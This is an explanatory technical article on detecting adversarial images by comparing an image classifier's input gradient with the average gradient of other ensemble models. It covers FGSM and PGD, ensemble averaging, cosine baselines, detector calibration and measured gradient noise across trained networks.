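# Comparing input gradients across models to detect adversarial images

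## Background: input gradients, attacks on image classifiers and ensembles

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered slightly to make an image classifier mislabel it. The change is often too faint for a person to notice. Researchers described this effect in deep neural networks in 2013, and nobody has eliminated it since. According to NIST, the US standards institute, AI systems "remain vulnerable to attacks" of this and other kinds. Many methods for making adversarial images rely on the input gradient, a list of numbers that measures how much a small change to each pixel would change the model's output.

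A defender can also compute input gradients. By running several models on the same picture, the defender can compare one model's gradient with the gradient of the whole group. An unusual angle between the two might reveal that an attacker has altered the picture. Finding out whether it does takes some fairly simple mathematics and a lot of measurement.

### From pixels to a loss

A digital image is an array of numbers. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) describes the common 8-bit format, in which each value runs from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A colour image has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, so each 32-by-32-pixel image in CIFAR-10, a standard research collection, contains 3,072 numbers. A classifier is a function that takes these numbers and returns a score, called a logit, for each class.

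Lecture slides from Stanford CS231n (2025), a computer vision course, work through a tiny case with four pixels (56, 231, 24, 2) and three classes. Each class has four weights and an offset. For "cat" the weights are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and the offset is 1.1, so the score is

0.2 × 56 − 0.5 × 231 + 0.1 × 24 + 2.0 × 2 + 1.1 = −96.8.

The weights for "dog" are 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0.0, and its score is 437.9. The score for "ship" is 60.75 (the slide shows 61.95, which leaves out the offset). The classifier picks the class with the highest score, which here is "dog". A deep network stacks many layers of such sums with simple nonlinear functions between them, but it still turns pixels into scores.

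The softmax function turns scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so the probability of class c is p_c = e^(s_c) / Σ_j e^(s_j). The usual loss, cross-entropy, is J = −log p_y, where y is the correct label. The loss rises from about 0.1 to 2.3 as the probability of the correct label falls from 0.9 to 0.1.

### The input gradient

The input gradient is the derivative of the loss, or of one class score, with respect to every pixel value, so it has the same shape as the image. In the four-pixel example, the input gradient of the cat score is the row of cat weights, so raising the fourth pixel by one raises the cat score by 2.0. In a deep network, the gradient changes from image to image and gives only a local linear approximation of the model's behaviour, as Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) call it in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness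 and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*.

Training uses the gradient of the same loss with respect to the model's weights, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss while the image stays fixed. The input gradient is taken with respect to the pixels, with the weights held fixed, and an attacker uses it to change the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. Backpropagation computes both gradients.

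The gradient of a class score and the gradient of the loss are easy to confuse, and papers use both. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) took the derivative of a class score and used its size at each pixel to rank pixels by influence, which gives a saliency map. Attacks mostly use the loss. The link between them follows from the derivative of cross-entropy with respect to a score, which *Why M Heads are Better than One* (2015), a paper on training ensembles, derives as p_j − 1 for the correct class and p_j for every other class. The chain rule then gives

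∇J = Σ_c p_c ∇s_c − ∇s_y,

where ∇ stands for the derivative with respect to the pixels. So the loss gradient is the probability-weighted average of all the score gradients, minus the score gradient of the correct class.

If the correct label in the example is "cat", the loss gradient is the dog weights minus the cat weights, (1.3, 1.8, 2.0, −2.0), because the model puts nearly all its probability on "dog". Brightening the first pixel raises the loss because it raises the dog score more than the cat score. If the correct label is "dog" instead, the loss gradient is multiplied by roughly 10^−164, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, while the gradient of the dog score is unchanged. A very confident model can therefore have a useless loss gradient even though its score gradient is still useful. This is one simple way to get gradient masking, a state in which gradients carry no useful information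 and gradient attacks fail although adversarial examples exist.

### FGSM and PGD

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It changes every pixel value by the same small amount ε (epsilon), upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y)).

Here ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The size of a change is measured with a norm. FGSM uses the maximum norm, under which no single value may change by more than ε. Other attacks limit the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an ε value is hard to interpret unless the norm is given. A targeted version of FGSM replaces the correct label with one the attacker wants and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

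A first-order estimate shows why such small changes matter. If the picture changes by η, the loss rises by about η · ∇J, the sum over all pixel values of the change times the gradient entry. Under FGSM every term is positive, so with n values and an average gradient size of m, the total is ε·m·n. This total grows with the number of pixel values, while the change to each stays at ε.

Suppose a CIFAR-sized image has values scaled from 0 to 1, the attack can change each value by 0.007 (close to two steps on the 0-to-255 scale), and the gradient entries have an illustrative average size of 0.1. Changing one pixel value then raises the loss by about 0.0007. Changing all 3,072 raises it by 2.15, enough to lower the probability of the correct label from 0.9 to about 0.1. Random noise of the same strength does far less because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. Goodfellow and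 colleagues point out that its expected dot product with any fixed vector is zero. If all gradient entries have the same size, the effect of noise on an image with n pixel values is typically smaller than that of FGSM by a factor of √n, here about 55.

The estimate is reliable only for very small steps. Many networks are linear only within small regions of the space of images, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that adversarial images lie many such regions away from their originals. One long step can therefore overshoot. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient at each new point. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use, each step is

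x_(t+1) = clip( x_t + α · sign(∇J(x_t, y)) ),

where α is the step size and "clip" pulls any value that has strayed more than ε from the original picture back to the limit. Implementations usually clip to the valid pixel range as well. The attack often begins at a random point within the budget. Since the gradient turns along the way, the finished perturbation need not line up with the gradient at the original picture, which matters to anyone hoping to recognise an attack by its direction.

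### The gradient of an ensemble

An ensemble is several models used together, usually by averaging their outputs. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) describes averaging the logits, the probabilities or the losses, in each case with weights w_k that add up to 1. These three options lead to different input gradients.

In the simplest case, an ensemble averages its members' logits. The derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, so the gradient of each ensemble score is exactly the average of the members' gradients for that score. The gradient of the ensemble's loss is generally not the average of the members' loss gradients, because it combines the averaged score gradients using the ensemble's probabilities, while each member's loss gradient uses that member's own probabilities. A member whose logits are ten times larger than the others' will tend to dominate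 the average.

With averaged probabilities the members' loss gradients do add up, but with unequal weights. For M equally weighted members, the derivation in *Why M Heads are Better than One* gives member m the weight

p_y^m / Σ_i p_y^i,

its share of the total probability that the members give to the label y. If three members give that label 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, their weights are 0.56, 0.38 and 0.06. A member that the attack has already fooled almost drops out. The confident member contributes little as well, for another reason: its own loss gradient is small. With only two classes and score gradients of similar size, the contributions stand in the ratio 3 : 8 : 3, and the undecided member counts for most.

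Averaging losses gives the plain average of the members' loss gradients. *Coupled Ensembles of Neural Networks* (2017) shows that averaging log-probabilities shifts all the class scores by the same amount compared with averaging logits, so the top class is the same either way. Two ensembles can therefore agree on the label of every picture and still have different loss gradients. Averaging logits and averaging probabilities are both still in use. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026), for instance, averages logits by default and compares that with averaging probabilities. A reported angle between "the ensemble's gradient" and a member's is hard to interpret without knowing what the ensemble averages.

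### The gradient cosine

The gradient cosine measures how far two input gradients g and h point the same way:

cos(g, h) = (g · h) / (‖g‖ ‖h‖),

where ‖g‖ is the Euclidean length of g. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones, and it ignores length. In the four-pixel example, the direction that raises the loss for "cat" and the direction that lowers the cat score have a cosine of 0.60, an angle of about 53 degrees. So even within one model, the choice between loss and class score can change the answer a good deal.

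To first order, a step along h raises the first model's loss by cos(g, h) times as much as a step of equal length along g. The cosine is therefore relevant to transfer, the success of an attack built on one model against another. Some papers compare only the signs of the gradients, as *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack* (2021) does. If no entry is zero, a cosine of 0.2 between sign vectors means that the two gradients have the same sign at 60% of pixel values.

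In thousands of dimensions, a cosine of 0.2 is far higher than chance would typically produce. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains why. If we draw two random directions in d dimensions and rotate the axes so that one of them lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the other's unit vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and since no axis is special, each square averages 1/d. The typical cosine is therefore about 1/√d in size. As d grows, the angle approaches a normal distribution around 90 degrees with a spread of 1/√d radians, a result that *On the distribution of angles between the N shortest vectors* (2010) traces back to Borel.

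For a CIFAR-sized image, the cosine between two random directions is typically around 1/√3,072, or 0.018, which is about one degree from perpendicular. A cosine of 0.2 is eleven times larger, and two random directions would reach it less than once in 10^25 draws.

Real gradients have structure that random directions lack. Neighbouring pixels tend to have related gradient entries, and models trained on the same pictures may respond similarly. If gradients varied along only a hundred or so independent directions, chance would give cosines of around 0.1, and 0.2 would be unremarkable. A comparison with chance can show that two gradients have something in common, but the relevant baseline for detecting attacks is the range of cosines on clean pictures, which has to be measured.

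### Who the attacker is

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask anyone who proposes a defence to state the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker's knowledge matters most when the defence compares several models.

An attacker may know only one model, either a member of the ensemble or a surrogate, which is a stand-in the attacker trained because the real target was out of reach. The attack follows that model's gradient and reaches the others only by transfer. A stronger attacker has every member and can treat the whole ensemble as a single differentiable model and run PGD on it, as *Strength in Numbers* (2018) does in its tests. An even stronger attacker also knows the detector and can mount an adaptive attack, searching for an image that gets the wrong label and passes the detector's check. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily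 Detected* (2017) calls this attacker a perfect-knowledge adversary, and uses "zero-knowledge" for an attacker who doesn't know that a detector exists.

The term "white-box" can be confusing here because it has two meanings. Carlini and colleagues use it for an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including the defence. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review of detectors, uses it for an attacker who knows the classifier, whether or not they also know the detector. A detector with good "white-box" results in the second sense may never have been tested against an attacker who was trying to evade it.

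Carlini and colleagues regard success against a zero-knowledge attacker as a bare minimum. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. A defender may keep a small secret, like an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and can't be extracted by querying the system. An ensemble's weights don't fit this description well, because replacing them requires retraining the models.

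### How to score a detector

A detector assigns each picture a number, such as a gradient cosine, and flags the picture if the number falls on the wrong side of a threshold. The detection rate is the share of attacked pictures it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean pictures it flags. Moving the threshold to catch more attacks also tends to flag more clean pictures, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

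The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every threshold, and ROC AUC is the area under it. AUC equals the chance that a random attacked picture gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. It is convenient because it needs no threshold, but a detector with a high AUC can still perform badly at low false-positive rates. For example, if a detector scores 5% of clean pictures as more suspicious than every attacked picture, and the other 95% as less suspicious than any attacked picture, its AUC is 0.95, but it detects no attacked pictures at a false-positive rate of 1%.

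Low false-positive rates matter because attacks are presumably rare in most settings. If one picture in a thousand is adversarial, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate will raise about 55 false alarms for every attack it catches.

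## The basic test: one model's gradient against an ensemble's

A defender who wants to compare gradients needs several models trained for the same task. One of them is the model under test, and the others serve as the reference. With M models, the test runs as follows:

1. Run the picture through all M models and choose the label that the gradients will refer to.
2. Compute the tested model's input gradient, g.
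3. Compute the input gradient of each of the other M − 1 models and average them. Call the average h.
4. Compute the gradient cosine, cos(g, h), and the norm ratio, ‖g‖ / ‖h‖.
5. Flag the picture if either number is unusual by the standard of clean pictures.

No published detector uses exactly this statistic, but researchers have published its parts for other purposes. The closest published method is for training. *Defending Adversarial Examples by Negative Correlation Ensemble* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) computes the cosine between each member's input gradient and the ensemble's mean gradient, which includes that member, and adds a second term for the gradients' lengths. It uses both terms as a penalty that pushes the members apart during training. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) also uses gradient cosines during training, but between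 pairs of members.

Most existing gradient-based detectors use only one model. *Beating Attackers At Their Own Games* (2020) trains a detector on angles between gradients from a single network, and *GradID* (2025) uses the gradients of one model's weights. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) compares the saliency maps of single models with the map of their five-model ensemble, but only by visual inspection. So there is no detection rate to quote for the test, and we have to judge it from the mathematics and from experiments with its parts.

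### Choosing the label

Computing an input gradient requires choosing a label, and the defender doesn't know the true one. One option is to use each model's own prediction, as *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models* (2023) does when it compares which pixels matter to different ensemble members. It uses predictions partly because some of its images come from outside the training classes. *Interpretability is a Kind of Safety* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) also uses the predicted class, in a detector built on one classifier's gradient maps. The alternative is to use the same label for all models, as *Saliency Diversified Deep Ensemble for Robustness to Adversaries* (2021) does when it compares members' saliency maps during training.

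If each gradient is computed for its model's own predicted label, and the tested model predicts "dog" while the others predict "cat", the cosine may be low simply because the labels differ. Using a common label compares how the models respond to the same class. The natural choice is the class that the other models predict together, since an attack that fools only the tested model doesn't change that prediction. The choice of common label can matter with ten classes, but not with two, because switching between two labels reverses both gradients and leaves their cosine unchanged.

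### Loss, class score or log-odds

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) shows that the gradient of cross-entropy equals 1 − p_y times the gradient of the negative log-odds, −log(p_y / (1 − p_y)), so the loss gradient shrinks by that factor as confidence in the label y grows. The paper is about language models' weights, but the same algebra holds for pixels. In exact arithmetic, the factor 1 − p_y affects only the length of a model's loss gradient, so the cosine between two single models' gradients would be the same with either quantity.

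The factors do affect the average, which gives more weight to less confident models. Suppose three reference models assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.9999 to the label. Their factors are 0.1, 0.01 and 0.0001, so if their log-odds gradients are equally long, the first model supplies about 91% of the total, and the ensemble gradient is little more than that model's gradient. Averaging the log-odds gradients instead avoids this.

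The shrinkage can be extreme. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, examined a CIFAR-10 model whose loss gradient was zero at almost every pixel value, which made PGD ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant restored the gradient without changing any predicted class, and gave a much more accurate estimate of the model's robustness.

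Using the gradient of one class score also avoids the shrinkage, but adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Two models can therefore give identical probabilities on every picture and still have different gradients for "cat". A difference between two class scores doesn't have this problem, and neither do the log-odds. Croce and Hein discuss one such difference as an alternative loss, the highest wrong score minus the correct one. The norm ratio is still sensitive to scale, though, because multiplying a two-class model's logits by ten makes its log-odds gradient ten times longer. The usual ratio therefore has to be measured on clean pictures, separately for each tested model.

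### Leaving the tested model out of the average

If the average includes the tested model, the model is partly being compared with itself. For example, if four models have perpendicular gradients of equal length, each gradient has a cosine of 0 with the mean of the other three, but 0.5 with the mean of all four. Part of that 0.5 would remain when the image is adversarial, because the average shifts with the tested model's gradient.

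The cosine also depends on the number of reference models. If all gradients are equally long and every pair has a cosine of 0.1, the tested model's cosine with the mean of four others is 0.18. As the number of reference models grows, this approaches 0.32, because averaging cancels the parts of their gradients that they don't share. A threshold found for one ensemble size therefore doesn't work for another.

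The same cancelling shortens the average. Four perpendicular gradients of equal length have a mean half as long, so the norm ratio would be 2 even on a clean picture. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) shows that, for infinitely wide networks that fit the data perfectly, averaging over the full Bayesian posterior (every setting of the weights, weighted by its probability given the data) cancels the gradient components perpendicular to the surface on which the data lie. A handful of trained networks is far from this extreme case. Still, a very short average is a warning sign, because its direction may depend heavily on which models are in it.

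There are two reasons to record gradient lengths. The first is that differences in length can confound comparisons between models. Adam, Duvenaud and colleagues (2018) warn of this in *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples*. They trained small digit classifiers with gradients of different sizes and found that attacks succeeded more often on those with longer gradients. The second is that length may help identify unusual inputs. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes the length of the loss gradient at the predicted label as a score for such inputs, with longer gradients counting as more suspicious. Only the norm ratio could detect a change in length.

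### The threshold and the cost

A simple way to set the threshold is to sort the cosines of many clean pictures and take, say, the lowest 1% as the alarm zone. Chance variation in the sample can make the true false-positive rate higher than that. Wan and Yang (2026), in *VoteAlign*, a detector for the image-and-text model CLIP, use a stricter rule called Neyman–Pearson calibration. It sorts n clean suspicion scores from lowest to highest and puts the threshold at the k-th score, where k is the smallest r for which

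Σ_(i=r)^n C(n, i) · (1 − α)^i · α^(n−i) ≤ δ.

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n, α is the target false-positive rate and δ is the accepted risk of exceeding it. For the gradient test, the suspicion score could be the negative of the cosine. The guarantee requires independent clean pictures from the same population as those the detector will process. With δ = 5%, the defender needs at least 299 of these pictures for α = 1% and at least 2,995 for α = 0.1%.

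If either the cosine or the norm ratio can trigger an alarm, their false-positive rates can add up, so each should get only part of the total allowed rate. Wan and Yang's detector, which uses CLIP's internal features, is a demanding benchmark. They report that it flags 99.97% of successful 40-step PGD attacks, with 27 false alarms among 100,000 clean pictures. These attacks target only the classifier, not the detector.

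Comparing the gradients of M models takes one forward pass and one backward pass through each model. A backward pass down to the pixels takes about as much compute as a forward pass, so the test takes about twice as much compute as comparing predictions. The defender can test each model in turn without further passes by subtracting that model's gradient from the total. To try both the common label and each model's own predicted label, the defender needs a second backward pass only through the models where the two labels differ.

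### Three linear classifiers

A small example shows what the cosine does under attack. Three linear classifiers sort three-pixel pictures into two classes, "plus" and "minus". Each multiplies the pixel values by its weights and predicts "plus" if the sum is positive. The weights are

A = (1, 2, 0), B = (1, 0, 2), C = (1, 0, −2).

On the picture (1, 0, 0), all three scores are 1. Each model's gradient for "plus" is its list of weights, and its gradient for "minus" is the same list with the signs reversed. The mean of B's and C's gradients for "plus" is (1, 0, 0) because their third weights cancel, so the cosine between A's gradient and that mean is 1/√5, or about 0.447.

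Now an attacker moves the picture a distance of 0.6 directly against A's weights, to (0.73, −0.54, 0). A's score falls to −0.34, so its prediction flips. B and C both score 0.73 and still predict "plus". If each model's gradient is computed using its own prediction as the label, A's gradient reverses and the cosine becomes −0.447, whereas the cosine stays at 0.447 if all the models use the same label.

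The table gives the result of testing A under this attack and several others. Distances are Euclidean.

| Attack | Distance moved | Scores of A, B, C | Cosine, own predictions | Cosine, common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.447 | 0.447 |
| Fool A | 0.6 | −0.34, 0.73, 0.73 | −0.447 | 0.447 |
| Fool B | 0.6 | 0.73, −0.34, 1.80 | 0 | 0.447 |
| Fool A and B | 0.6 | −0.04, −0.04, 1.35 | 0 | 0.447 |
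| Fool all three | 1.1 | −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | 0.447 | 0.447 |

With own-prediction labels, the cosine changes whenever the classifiers disagree. If the attacker fools all three, the cosine returns to its clean value and the test misses the attack. This happens along the first axis, the only one on which all three weights have the same sign. Flipping A alone takes a shift of just over 0.447, flipping A and B together takes just over 0.577, and flipping all three takes just over 1. An attacker limited to a shift between 0.447 and 1 can therefore fool A, but not without making the classifiers disagree.

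An attack can fool all the reference models even when their gradients are dissimilar. The gradients of B and C have a cosine of −0.6, so a step against either gradient raises the other model's score, yet the shift along the first axis flips both models. Adam and colleagues illustrate a related failure with two perpendicular gradients, where an iterative attack that alternates between the models can fool both.

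The result also depends on which model is under test. On the clean picture, the cosine between B's gradient and the mean of A's and C's is −0.258, although all three classifiers are correct and equally confident. If an attack changes only B's prediction and each gradient is computed with its model's own predicted label, the cosine becomes +0.258. A detector that flags only low cosines would then rate the attacked picture as less suspicious than the clean one. Squaring the cosine, as *DRIFT* (2025) does in a method that uses different image filters to make a classifier robust, would hide the change, because both values have the same square.

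For linear models, the test only measures disagreement between their predictions. Their score gradients are the same for every picture, so an attack can change the cosine only by changing the labels. Using loss gradients instead adds only the effect of the predicted probabilities. Suppose each score in the example is the log-odds of "plus". When the attacker fools A, the norm ratio of the loss gradients for "plus" rises from 2.24 to 4.02, because A's probability for "plus" drops from 0.73 to 0.42 while the other models' probabilities drop only to 0.68. With more than two classes, a linear model's loss gradient can also change direction, but only because the probabilities change.

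The defender gets all of those probabilities from the forward pass. *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples* (2017) skips the gradients and flags an image when the ensemble members agree little. Some evidence suggests that the overlap extends to real networks. *Diversifying Deep Ensembles* (2023) found on four image datasets that members with more similar saliency maps usually agree more in their predictions, though it used GradCAM maps instead of plain input gradients.

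### A very confident attack

An attacker can keep altering the image after the label has flipped, until the model is almost certain of the wrong class. If the defender takes the gradient of the loss, using the model's own prediction as the label, that gradient becomes tiny, and a factor that should affect only its length starts to affect its direction too.

The cause is rounding in 32-bit arithmetic, where p_y becomes exactly 1 once it is within about 3 × 10^−8 of 1. With two classes, this happens when the chosen label's logit leads by roughly 17. The chosen label's term in the loss gradient then vanishes because it has the factor p_y − 1, while the tiny terms for the other classes remain. For a model with the cat and dog weights from the four-pixel example and a lead of 20 for "dog", the true gradient points along the cat weights minus the dog weights, but the computed one points along the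 cat weights alone. These directions are 53 degrees apart, so the error could easily set off an alarm or suppress one.

*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) gives a numerical example from a different setting, training one network to copy another's probabilities. When the two sets of probabilities nearly match, standard code makes one gradient entry almost three times too small and reverses the sign of another. Rounding errors also affect gradients on clean pictures, since networks are often very sure of correct answers too. These errors would widen the range of cosines on clean pictures, so the defender would need a looser threshold.

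Gradient length can also mislead. *Gradient Similarity* (2018), which describes a single-model detector, found longer gradients on attacked inputs than on the originals for every attack except BIM-B, an iterative attack that continues after the label has changed. This exception fits the factor 1 − p_y, which would shrink the gradient of a confidently fooled model. Using the same label for every model has the opposite effect on the norm ratio. The fooled model gives the other models' label a probability near zero, so its loss gradient is close to full length while theirs may be tiny.

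Computing the log-odds gradient directly from the logits removes most of the rounding problem. Once a probability has been rounded, subtracting 1 from it and dividing by the result can't recover the information lost in rounding.

### What curvature could add

Any information beyond the predictions has to come from curvature, that is, from gradients that turn as the picture changes. After a small step of length α in direction v, the gradient is approximately g + αHv, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. *SORA* (2026), a paper on training robust models, derives how far the gradient turns:

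1 − cos(g, g′) ≈ (α² / 2) · ‖h_⊥‖²,

where g′ is the new gradient and h_⊥ is the part of Hv/‖g‖ that is perpendicular to g. For a linear score H is zero and nothing turns. The division by ‖g‖ means that, for the same curvature, a short gradient turns more easily than a long one.

Wang and colleagues argue that attacks may leave a trace in the gradient map because the attacker limits how far the picture moves but doesn't deliberately limit how far the map moves. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't establish whether a cosine between models would rise or fall. Suppose that classifier A in the example also adds the square of the second pixel value to its score. On the clean picture that value is zero, so the score, gradient and cosine don't change. After the same shift of 0.6, A is still fooled, with a score of −0.05, but its gradient for "plus" is now (1, 0.93, 0) and the common-label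 cosine has risen from 0.447 to 0.73. If A subtracts the square instead, the score is −0.63 and the cosine falls to 0.31. The attack now changes the cosine, which it didn't do in the linear version, and the direction of the change depends on the model's curvature. Without measurements, the defender would have to treat both unusually high and unusually low cosines as suspicious.

Input gradients in real networks change direction during an attack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) measured the cosine between successive input gradients along the path of a PGD attack. At the first step, it averaged 0.758 (an angle of about 41 degrees) for a model trained on attacks with a budget of 0.1, and 0.198 (about 79 degrees) for one trained with a budget of 0.2. The cosines also varied widely between images, with standard deviations of 0.208 and 0.300.

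A turned gradient isn't enough to show that a picture was attacked. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) interprets the cosine between gradients at nearby points as a measure of how sensitive a model is to random noise, so camera noise or image compression might also turn gradients. The defender also can't measure the turn directly, because they see only the picture that arrives and not the original. The test is whether the angle between the tested model's gradient and the others is rare on clean pictures, where the cosine already varies. If all the gradients turn together, the cosine stays the same. An attack on the whole ensemble may have roughly this effect, since it follows the models' combined gradient, but the algebra alone isn't enough to tell whether it does.

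An experiment could separate curvature from disagreement by comparing clean and attacked pictures on which all the models predict the same class, with similar confidence in both groups. Labels and probabilities would then reveal little about which pictures were attacked. If the common-label cosine still had a ROC AUC well above 0.5, the backward passes would be adding information that the predictions lack. Otherwise, comparing predictions would work just as well with about half the compute.

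## How far gradients differ between models on clean images

The baseline for the gradient test is the range of cosines between different models' gradients on clean images. Even on these images, separately trained models often respond to different pixels. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) found in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* that the part of the input gradient that comes from randomness in training is usually larger than the part that similar models share.

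### Thirty networks from one recipe

Woerl and colleagues trained 30 copies of ResNet18, a common 18-layer image classifier, on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photo collection, at 128 by 128 pixels. The copies differed only in their random starting weights and in how the pictures were randomly grouped into training batches. Their validation accuracies were similar, between 87.4% and 89.1%.

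For each validation picture, they computed the input gradient g of the logits, which avoids the shrinkage that comes with very confident predictions. They then treated the networks as random draws from everything the recipe could produce, and defined

μ = E[g],  σ² = E[(g − μ)²],  SNR = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖.

Here μ is the mean gradient, which has the same shape as the image, and σ² is the variance at each pixel value. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the length of the mean gradient divided by the total standard deviation over all pixel values. If the SNR is 1, the shared and random parts of the gradient are equally large.

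The signal-to-noise ratio averaged 0.59 for the 30 ResNet18 networks, so the noise was about 70% larger than the signal. Woerl and colleagues repeated the measurement with two deeper networks, VGG19 and ResNet101, and with CIFAR-10 images. The average ratio ranged from 0.44 to 0.59 across the three architectures and two datasets.

Besides adding fine speckle, the noise can change which regions of an image a gradient highlights. On a picture of a golf ball, the regions highlighted by a single network's gradient hardly overlapped with those highlighted by the mean gradient. Hand-picked examples like this one show how far two good classifiers can differ, but not how often they differ that much.

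To check whether the fast training schedule had caused the noise, Woerl and colleagues trained another 30 networks with plain stochastic gradient descent. The ratio was 0.79, compared with 0.59 in the first experiment. They regard the two results as similar, and both are below 1, but the difference matters for a detector.

### From the noise ratio to an expected cosine

The ratio leads to a prediction for the gradient cosine. For a given picture, write model i's gradient as g_i = μ + n_i, the shared part plus that model's own deviation. The deviations average to zero, and since each model has its own random seed, those of different models are independent. The dot product of two models' gradients therefore averages ‖μ‖², while the squared length of one gradient averages ‖μ‖² + ‖σ‖². Writing s for the signal-to-noise ratio and dividing the first by the second gives a typical cosine of

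s² / (1 + s²) between two models,

s / √(1 + s²) between one model and the full mean μ, and

s² / √((1 + s²)(s² + 1/K)) between one model and the average of K others.

Averaging K models divides the noise variance by K, which gives the term 1/K. The table applies the formulas to the lowest and highest ratios from the main measurements and to the ratio from the plain training schedule.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Two models | One model and 4 others | One model and 10 others | One model and the full mean |
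|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

When the gradient component that models share is 0.59 times as long as each model's own noise, the tested model's gradient on a clean image typically has a cosine of 0.45 with the average gradient of ten other models, an angle of about 63 degrees. Adding more reference models can't raise the cosine above 0.51, because averaging them doesn't remove the tested model's own noise. The norm ratio is also far from 1, since the tested model's gradient is about 1.7 times as long as the average of the ten others.

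These estimates assume that the reference models come from the same recipe as the tested one, without any training that pushes their gradients apart or together. They also assume that the gradients are about equally long, because differences in length can make the models look less aligned than they are. For example, suppose half the models have a gradient of length 1 and the other half a gradient of length 3, all in the same direction. The mean length is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so s = 2 and the formula predicts a cosine of 0.8, although every true cosine is 1.

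There is also a smaller error in the opposite direction, because the average of 30 gradients still contains a thirtieth of the noise variance, which inflates the measured signal. Subtracting this variance lowers a ratio of 0.59 to about 0.56 and the cosine with ten other models from 0.45 to about 0.43. The published ratios are also averages over images, and because the formulas aren't linear, putting in an average ratio doesn't give exactly the average cosine.

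### Why the spread causes false alarms

A low typical cosine wouldn't be a problem if it were the same for every clean picture. If the noise were independent at each of the 49,152 pixel values of an Imagenette picture and s were always 0.59, the cosine between two models would be 0.26 with a spread of about 0.004, so even a tiny shift would stand out.

Real gradient noise has large-scale structure, as the golf ball shows. If it varied along only a hundred or so independent directions, the spread would be about 0.09. The ratio s also varies between pictures. The expected cosine against ten other models is 0.20 for a picture with s = 0.3 and 0.63 for one with s = 0.9. A defender who sees a cosine of 0.20 can't tell whether an attack has changed the direction of the tested model's gradient or the models agree little on that picture anyway.

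The more the cosines vary among clean images, the harder it is to detect attacks. As an invented but plausible example, suppose the cosines of clean images follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.15, and attacks lower the cosine by 0.20 on average without changing the spread. For a false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold has to be about 0.10, and the detector catches only 16% of attacks, although its ROC AUC is 0.83. If the standard deviation were 0.05, the detector would catch 95% of attacks at the same false-positive rate.

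The models' confidence probably won't help the defender much in predicting which clean images will have low cosines, because Woerl and colleagues found no correlation between the quality of a prediction and the signal-to-noise ratio. The class might help, since some Imagenette classes had higher ratios than others, and the pattern was similar for all three architectures. A separate threshold for each class could therefore remove some of the spread, if the defender takes the class from the reference models and the attack hasn't fooled them too.

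### Where the noise comes from, and how much a defender can remove

In a separate comparison of ResNet18 ensembles, giving all the models the same starting weights made their gradients more alike. The signal-to-noise ratio rose from 0.694 to 0.830, which corresponds to an increase in the pairwise cosine from 0.33 to 0.41. If the gradients in both ensembles are equally long on average, different starting weights account for only about an eighth of the noise variance. The rest remains when the networks differ only in the random choices made during training.

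Direct measurements of cosine similarity lead to the same conclusion. Wang, Siskind and Wang (2024), in *Great Minds Think Alike*, trained 100 networks from each of two sets of starting weights. Pairs with the same starting weights had average cosines of 0.088 and 0.086 in the two sets, compared with 0.075 for pairs with different starting weights. When the starting weights differed, using the same batch order raised the average only to 0.076.

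Architecture has a larger effect. Woerl and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The networks had one to four convolutional layers and 4 to 128 filters, and they trained 20 for each combination. The ratio rose roughly with the square root of the number of filters and fell as layers were added. Adding nonlinear operations lowered it most, whether ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, or max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small region. Networks with one convolutional layer and no nonlinearity had some of the best ratios.

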